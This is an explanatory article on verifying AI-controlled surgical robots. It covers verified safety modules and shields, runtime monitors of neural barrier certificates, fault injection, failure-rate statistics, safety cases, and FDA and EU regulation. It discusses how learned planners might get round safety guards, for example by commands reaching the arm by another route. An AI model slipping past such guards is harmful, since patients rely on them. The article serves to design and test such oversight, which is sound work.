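*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) describes a design called FEARL. A large controller interprets the camera images and the instruction, then summarises them as a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small safety module takes this summary and simple sensor readings, such as distances to obstacles, and chooses the robot's action. The module has two layers of 32 neurons, or about 2,000 parameters in the version that uses SmolVLA as the controller.

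The verifier checks only the small module. Each rule must hold for every possible summary, so a mistaken controller can't cause a violation in the verified region. For example, if an obstacle is directly ahead, the module must not drive forward, whatever summary the controller produces from the picture. Developers could therefore replace the controller without verifying the module again, as long as the module stayed the same.

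Before the robot runs, the verifier divides the module's inputs into a certified region and a remainder. During operation, the module's actions in the certified region go straight to the robot. Elsewhere, a shield checks each action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Corsi, Kim and Fox tested this on simulated navigation tasks:

| Task | Certified share of inputs | Violations, without → with shield | Success, without → with shield |
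|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% → 0% | 73.1% → 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 80.1% → 68.2% |
| Outdoor four-legged robot | 82.7% | 1.6% → 0% | 89.6% → 87.2% |

The offline calculation took less than an hour for each task. The SmolVLA version's success rate fell by 12 percentage points although the shield replaced only about 1% of its actions, so a few interventions can disrupt a task considerably. A real indoor robot collided in 5 of 18 trials without the shield and in none of 18 with it. With so few trials, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence.

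The certificate is also weaker than the word suggests. To save time, the verifier samples the inputs and allows up to 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, with 99.99% confidence. That is a share of the possible inputs, not of the robot's time. Suppose the robot visits some states 20 times as often as it would if it spread its time evenly. For the indoor robot with the custom controller, the proven limit on violations is then:

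`0.005 × 20 × 0.789 ≈ 0.08`

This would allow a violation in 8% of steps, although the team observed none. Surgery makes the problem worse because the instruments are within a few millimetres of the same two tubes most of the time.

In the running example, the simplest remedy is to check every command. FEARL skips the shield in certified states partly because a shield can be slow, but looking up a command in the guard's table takes almost no time. Verification would still help estimate how often a planner will need the guard.

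FEARL can't identify the duct either. Corsi, Kim and Fox limit their rules to facts that simple sensors can measure and leave out facts that depend on interpreting an image.

### Checking only the near future

Another way to reduce the work is to verify only the states that the robot could reach soon. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) applies this to neural certificates. In its example, the certificate is a barrier function like the one that kept the tool away from a vessel, except that a neural network has learned it. The barrier needs checking because it may fail if the network has learned it wrongly.

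Checking a planner at every point in the state space becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional system has 100⁶, or a trillion, points to check, while a single path through the same space has only about 100. Nobody knows the robot's exact path in advance, but the robot can reach only a limited region in a short time.

At each step, the monitor calculates every state the system could reach within a set time, given the limits on its controls. If none of them is dangerous, operation continues. Otherwise, the monitor checks the certificate where the set of reachable states crosses the barrier, and triggers a fallback if the check fails. The monitor doesn't need access to the controller's internals, so it would work with any planner.

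Henzinger and colleagues tested the method on a simulated satellite approaching another. A conventional verifier took 50 seconds to check a certificate with two layers of eight neurons, and timed out after two hours on one with eight layers of 16. The monitor used less than 16 of the 100 milliseconds available per step, on average. On the larger certificate, it found violations in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 4 seconds ahead, and in 164 when it checked 20 seconds ahead.

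The method needs a model that predicts how the system will move. Satellites follow well-known equations, whereas a stretched duct doesn't, so a surgical monitor would have to look much less far ahead. In the earlier stopping example, a tool moving at 20 mm/s took 0.1 seconds to stop. The method also needs two extra control intervals to finish its calculation. With intervals of 10 milliseconds, the tool could travel at most this far:

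`20 × (0.1 + 2 × 0.01) = 2.4 mm`

That distance is practical to check. Over a full second, the region would extend 20 mm and include nearly everything around the duct, so the monitor would have to check the barrier almost constantly.

### Choosing what to verify

Engineers draw different conclusions from these limits:

| Strategy | Argument for it | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Verify only the guard | The proof is complete for its model and survives retraining of the planner | Wrong sensor readings, harmful commands that the table permits, and a planner that rarely finishes |
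| Verify a small learned module | It can adapt its actions while obeying proven rules | Anything its sensors can't measure, and the part of its inputs without a certificate |
| Train the planner under constraints | It makes fewer dangerous proposals, so the guard has less to catch | Rare inputs on which the planner still breaks the rules |
| Rely on statistical evidence | It tests the real planner with real images, including facts that have no formula | Rare failures, and hospitals or patients unlike those in the tests |

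For the order of clips and cuts, the guard is the best place to put the effort, because its table already contains the whole rule and a learned module could at best reproduce it. A small learned module is more attractive for motion, where a fixed limit can be clumsy and the best way around an obstacle varies.

Constrained training is worthwhile even though it doesn't prove that a planner is safe. In the tissue retraction study, the penalty reduced the average violation rate to about a ninth of what it was without the penalty. If out-of-order cuts fell by the same factor, the number that got past a guard would too, provided the guard misreads a fixed share of scenes. But nobody has shown that the improvement carries over to a planner that works from images.

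Supporters of statistical evidence have a good case on perception. Misidentifying the cystic duct is the most dangerous error in the example, and at present only tests on real anatomy can measure how often the network makes it. Corsi, Kim and Fox object that showing very high reliability this way takes an infeasible number of trials, and that failures can still appear in conditions the trials left out. Their objection is strong for the order of steps, where a proof can be used instead, but no such proof is available for identifying the duct.

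## Testing the whole system and making the case for approval

Tests on real anatomy are slow and can be dangerous, so a manufacturer starts in simulation and moves towards patients in stages.

### From simulation to patients

| Stage | What it can reveal about the guard | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Wrong rows in the table, dead ends, endless refusals | Whether the sensors read real tissue correctly |
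| Fault injection | Its response when a command, sensor or power supply goes wrong | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Tissue outside the body | Miscounted clips, blades in the wrong place | Its response to bleeding and breathing |
| Live animals | Whether the safe states work on moving, bleeding tissue | Rare failures, and problems with human anatomy |
| Supervised use in patients | Misread human anatomy, slow handovers, needless refusals | Very rare failures |

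A simulator holds the true number of clips on the duct, so a program can compare that number with the guard's record after every step. The simulator can also run the planner and the guard together for a million operations. This may expose behavior that doesn't appear when either is tested alone, such as a planner that lets go of the gallbladder after every refusal. But if the same engineers wrote the simulator and the transition table, both may leave out the same thing. For example, a simulator without branched arteries can't show what the guard does when an artery branches.

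Testing on pig organs, the stage SRT-H reached with its eight trials, lets the team place real clips and then open the tube to check whether each clip closed it. The team can also prepare scenes that might cause the guard to err, such as a clip that grips only half the duct.

Tests on live animals add bleeding, breathing and smoke. HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στο χειρουργείο* recounts that STAR, SRT-H's predecessor, operated on the intestine of a live pig. To test the guard, a team could let a small vessel bleed in an anaesthetised animal, then check that the grasper keeps its grip and the surgeon gains control at once. Ethics and cost keep the number of animals small, so this stage is better for correcting the list of safe states than for measuring a failure rate.

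The first stage of testing in patients can leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes "shadow deployment", in which a device runs during real care without affecting it. A surgeon would operate as usual while the guard recorded which steps it would have refused. Surgeons rarely cut out of order, so this mostly measures false refusals. To measure how often the guard fails to refuse a wrong cut, a program can also send "cut the duct" to the guard alone at moments when the cut would be wrong. This tests the guard on human anatomy with no risk from the scissors, provided the surgeon's instruments carry the same sensors as the robot's.

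After that, the robot acts while a surgeon stands ready to take over. In the United States, such a trial can run under an investigational device exemption, which allows a study but not sales. Asharq Al-Awsat's *الجراحة عن بُعد* describes one from October 2026, in which a surgeon in Florida removed the prostate of a patient about 56 km away while a team at the bedside waited to take over. A person steered that robot throughout. In dnoticias.pt's *Cirurgia robótica avança com IA, mas médicos têm que continuar no controlo* (2026), the Hong Kong surgeon Philip Chiu says his team has started trials with AI assistance, though he expects surgeons to keep control.

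Supervision is limited because the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a set of FDA slides, puts this first among the risks of autonomy. Scissors close too fast for a surgeon to react, so early trials should require the surgeon to approve each cut beforehand. The team should also count every intervention as a failure unless a review finds that it was unnecessary, because otherwise an alert surgeon would make an unsafe robot look safe.

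### Injecting faults

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and record what the system does.

| Injected fault | Correct response | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Cut the duct" with two clips on it | Refuse, and keep the scissors' motor off | The command reaches the arm by another route |
| A command that isn't on the list | Treat it as no command | The software picks the nearest match |
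| Camera pictures arrive 300 ms late | Discard them and go to the safe state for the step | The guard checks an old position |
| The camera repeats one picture with new time stamps | Notice that the picture has frozen | The guard keeps counting three clips |
| The guard loses power as the scissors approach | Scissors can't close, left arm keeps its grip | Every motor loses power and the gallbladder drops |
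| The planner's computer freezes | Go to the safe state for the step | The arm carries on towards its last target |

A delay matters because the tool keeps moving. At 20 mm/s, a picture that is 300 ms old puts the tool this far from its real position:

`20 × 0.3 = 6 mm`

That is four times the stopping distance from the earlier example. The guard can catch late pictures by checking their age, but a frozen picture with fresh time stamps passes that check. The guard can catch a frozen picture by comparing it with the arm's joint sensors, since an instrument that moves should also move in the picture.

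The same fault can be harmless while the arm goes back for a clip and dangerous while the blades close, so the team has to test each fault during every task. With 40 faults and 17 tasks, that is 680 tests. Pairs of faults are also worth testing, because the first may go unnoticed for months and a second could occur in that time. The 40 faults form 780 pairs, which adds 13,260 tests. A simulator can run them all, and engineers can then repeat the tests with the worst results on the real robot.

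Injecting many faults proves little by itself, because many may have no effect, as in the RAVEN II experiments. A manufacturer should therefore report how many faults reached the part of the guard meant to handle them.

### How many operations without a failure

Suppose each operation fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n operations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with such a run is the one that makes this chance 5%:

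`(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05`

For SRT-H's eight successes in eight trials:

`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31`

| Operations without a failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| About 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 3 million | 1 in 1,000,000 |

For long runs, the limit is close to 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The number in the last row equals the number of gallbladder removals in the United States over four years.

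A single failure raises the requirement for 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 operations to about 4,700. A good robot can also fail the test through bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than required, its chance of completing 3,000 operations without a failure is:

`0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74`

About one such robot in four would therefore fail. The team also has to set the number of operations in advance, because stopping after a lucky run makes the robot look safer than it is.

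These limits apply only to operations like the ones in the test. For example, a long run of tests on healthy gallbladders doesn't establish a failure rate for inflamed ones.

### Sending the guard bad commands on purpose

Nobody can run three million test operations, but the earlier example split the target of one in a million into two parts that are easier to test: at most one out-of-order proposal in 200 operations, and at most 1 miss in 5,000 such proposals. Showing the planner's part takes about 600 operations without an out-of-order proposal. The guard's part takes the 15,000 bad proposals calculated earlier, with no misses. If the team waited for the planner to make them, it would need 15,000 × 200 operations, which is three million again. If engineers send the bad commands themselves, at 20 different moments in each operation, they need only:

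`15,000 ÷ 20 = 750 operations`

Two separate results at 95% confidence guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. For 95% overall, the team needs 97.5% for each, which takes about 740 operations for the planner and 18,400 commands for the guard.

A program can check the guard's table by trying all 20 commands in all 54 states, so the table needs no statistical testing. The 15,000 trials measure how often the guard misreads the state, and the shortcut depends on two assumptions about those trials.

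One is that the trials are independent. Twenty scenes from one operation share the same anatomy, lighting and camera. If the results within an operation have a correlation of 0.2, the 20 scenes are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

`20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 4.2`

The team then needs about 3,600 operations. That is five times as many as before, though still far fewer than three million.

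The other assumption is more dangerous. The test scenes have to resemble those in which the planner really makes mistakes. Suppose the guard misses 1 bad command in 10,000 when the view is clear and 1 in 100 when smoke or bile obscures it. If 1% of the test scenes are obscured, the average is:

`(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0002`

That is 1 in 5,000, so the guard passes. But the planner has the same trouble with smoke. If half of its bad proposals come in obscured scenes, the rate becomes:

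`(0.5 × 0.0001) + (0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.005`

The guard now misses 1 bad proposal in 200, so a million operations contain 25 out-of-order cuts instead of one. Engineers therefore need to save the scene whenever the planner picks any wrong next step, and build the test from scenes like those. A planner that is 97% accurate will still make enough mistakes to provide plenty of them.

Sending a bad command straight to the guard tests whether the guard rejects it, but only a command that starts at the planner's output can reveal a route around the guard.

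### A safety case for the clipping robot

A safety case is a structured document that explains why a system is safe enough for a stated use. It consists of claims, the evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. FDA already recommends one for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. For the running example, the top claim could be that in patients with one cystic duct and one cystic artery, at most one operation in a million includes an out-of-order cut. It would rest on smaller claims:

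| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The planner proposes an out-of-order cut in at most 1 operation in 200 | Operations on organs and in supervised trials | Patients unlike those in the trials |
| With a correct clip count, the guard refuses every such cut | Model checking, and a test of every command in every state | An installed table that differs from the checked one |
| The guard misreads the count in at most 1 bad proposal in 6,000 | Injected commands on real tissue | Test scenes that are too easy |
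| The scissors stay open after a refusal, except in 1 case in 30,000 | Fault injection and measured failure rates of the parts | A fault shared by the guard and the interlock |

The last two claims have to share the guard's total allowance of 1 miss in 5,000:

`1/6,000 + 1/30,000 = 1/5,000`

With the stricter limit, the clip count test needs about 18,000 scenes instead of 15,000. The argument is simple addition and multiplication, so a reviewer can immediately see which claim the total depends on most.

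A refusal can also cause harm, so the manufacturer needs a separate claim that the robot reaches a safe state at every step, with evidence from live animals and simulated handovers. The manufacturer also needs a separate claim about the risk of cutting the wrong tube, with evidence that includes how often surgeons accept a wrong tube in simulated operations. That claim would probably be the weakest part of the case at present.

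People writing a safety case can end up collecting support for a conclusion they already hold. The Nimrod Review, a British inquiry that reported in 2009, found this in the safety case for a type of Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, one of which had caught fire in the air in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. The last column of the table can partly remedy this problem if the manufacturer pays someone outside the project to try to make each entry come true.

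### When the software changes

A safety case describes one version of the robot. Each change reopens some of its claims:

| Change | Claims that stand | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained planner, same commands | The table and the interlock | The planner's error rate, and the choice of difficult scenes |
| New row in the whitelist | The interlock, and usually the clip count | Model checking, the test of every command in every state, and any new sensing |
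| Retrained clip counter | The table, the interlock and the planner's error rate | The full test of the clip count |

Retraining the planner doesn't affect the proof of the table, but it can invalidate the guard's measured miss rate, because the new planner may make its mistakes in different scenes. For example, the old planner might have failed in smoke, while the new one fails when a fold of tissue hides a clip.

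To test a new clip counter, the team can replay recorded scenes, which takes less work than repeating the operations. But after several versions the developers will have tuned the network to those recordings, even without meaning to, so they need to set aside some unused scenes for testing each release.

In the United States, a manufacturer can agree on such changes with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application. The plan describes each change, gives the test method and the required result, and assesses the risks. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

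A retrained planner with the same list of commands would suit such a plan, because the manufacturer can state the test beforehand. A retrained clip counter might too, if the plan specifies the 18,000 scenes and the pass mark. A whitelist row that lets the robot operate on branched arteries probably would not, because it extends the robot's use to patients FDA never considered. Small corrections, such as adding a missing recovery row, are harder to decide. The manufacturer wants to install them quickly, but each new row permits something the guard used to block. A sensible plan would cover rows that only add preconditions and require the manufacturer to submit the rest to FDA.

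If a planner is built on another company's model, that company may update the model without warning. Covington reports that the FDA holds the device maker responsible for evaluating the finished device. The simplest protection is to run a fixed copy of the model inside the robot.

### FDA's position in December 2026

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Surgeon-controlled robots are generally in Class II, the middle class, where a manufacturer usually has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Agler warns that adding autonomy may move a Class II device to premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. None of her examples of existing AI-enabled devices does anything close to cutting a duct. Moon Surgical's Maestro, for example, moves the camera to keep an instrument centered in the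 picture.

In September 2026, FDA released draft guidance on applications to market robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the 50-page document covers system delays, control of motion and position, software and clinical data, among other subjects. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by the insurer Medmarc, says it appears to be the first formal guidance on such robots from FDA's device centre.

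Medmarc reports that the draft excludes autonomous robots and those that a surgeon operates from outside the operating room, although FDA considers some of the draft's advice relevant to them. The draft does cover robots under a practitioner's "direct control or supervision". A robot that chooses each cut while a surgeon watches seems to fit both descriptions, since it is autonomous but supervised. Its manufacturer would do well to ask FDA whether the draft applies before designing the trials. According to Agler, written feedback on such a question takes about 70 days.

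Industry and patient groups have asked FDA to limit the draft's cybersecurity requirements, align it with other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and simulation, according to *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists. The last request matters most for a guard, because only simulation can supply millions of tests.

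FDA scheduled a public workshop on robots with autonomous or remote capabilities for 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), describes the workshop as an exchange of ideas to support the evaluation of benefits and risks. Medmarc lists terminology, technical considerations and future policy among the subjects. A workshop sets no requirements, so manufacturers can't treat the discussion as a standard to meet.

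### Two axes of risk

In August 2026, FDA also published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It may not apply to a planner like SRT-H's, which picks from a fixed list of sentences, but it would probably apply to one built on a large language model.

The paper grades risk by the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe, and by what the software does. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels for the second criterion: non-directive, action directing, action taking under a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A planner that cuts the duct while a surgeon supervises is at the third level, and the consequences of a wrong output are severe. If the surgeon leaves, the planner moves to the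 fourth level.

Lenz compares the two axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, because harm becomes more likely as human oversight decreases. A good guard also makes harm less likely, but the scheme doesn't account for this, because a guard changes neither the planner's degree of autonomy nor the consequence of a wrong cut. Two otherwise identical robots, one with a guard and one without, would occupy the same place on the chart. A manufacturer would have to argue for the guard's value separately, and a safety case is a natural way to do it. Covington adds that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each part of the chart requires, or how the chart relates to the three device classes.

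FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz reports that the agency has been reluctant to do this. In the running example, monitoring injuries would be far too slow to reveal an unsafe robot. If hospitals performed 10,000 of these operations a year, a robot that met its target would make an out-of-order cut about once a century. A robot a hundred times worse would still make only about one a year, and each would hurt a patient.

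Refusals are much more informative. At one bad proposal in 200 operations, the guard would correctly refuse about 50 cuts a year. If a new planner doubled that to 100, the manufacturer would notice within months, probably before the extra errors had injured anyone. A drop in refusals also needs investigation, because it may mean the guard has started to miss bad commands.

FDA's digital health director, Rick Abramson, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington thinks that guidance could take months or years.

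### The European Union

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation covers the whole robot, and an independent organisation called a notified body must assess it before it goes on sale. The regulation puts a treatment device in its highest class if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. A planner that decides from camera images whether to cut may fit that description, so the manufacturer should settle the class with the notified body early.

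The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component of a medical device that a notified body must assess. A clip-counting network is clearly such a component, and the planner probably is too, because its failure can endanger the patient. A handwritten transition table is probably not AI under the Act. The duties include risk management, control of training data, automatic logs and human oversight. The 2026 Omnibus postponed them to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, but the Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

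The Act has a counterpart to FDA's change control plans. If the manufacturer describes a change to a system that keeps learning, and the notified body assesses it at the start, the manufacturer can make that change later without a new assessment under the Act. The manufacturer still has to check whether the Medical Device Regulation requires approval of the same change.

### Robots that keep learning after approval

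Alejandro Granados, Prokar Dasgupta and colleagues at King's College London argued in *Frontiers in Science* in May 2026 that the current approval system fits such robots poorly. Regulators authorise a device in the form the manufacturer submits, but a robot that learns can change afterwards. According to the journal's summary, *AI-embodied surgical robots can revolutionize surgery*, they propose new licensing pathways and device classifications, stronger monitoring after approval, and revised compliance standards. They also want clinical trials to use standard measures of how AI software performs and how people work with it, and surgeons to remain the main decision-makers.

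A standard way of counting surgeons' interventions in trials would let a hospital compare two robots. It can't do this when one team counts a surgeon taking over as a failure and another counts it as normal use.

The case for new licensing pathways depends on whether a surgical planner needs to learn while in use. Change control plans already allow a manufacturer to collect recordings from hospitals, retrain the planner in its own laboratory, test it and release it as a new version. If the robot changed between patients, there would be no time to repeat the 600 operations used to estimate its error rate. The guard would still enforce the order of the steps, but nobody could say how often it had to intervene.
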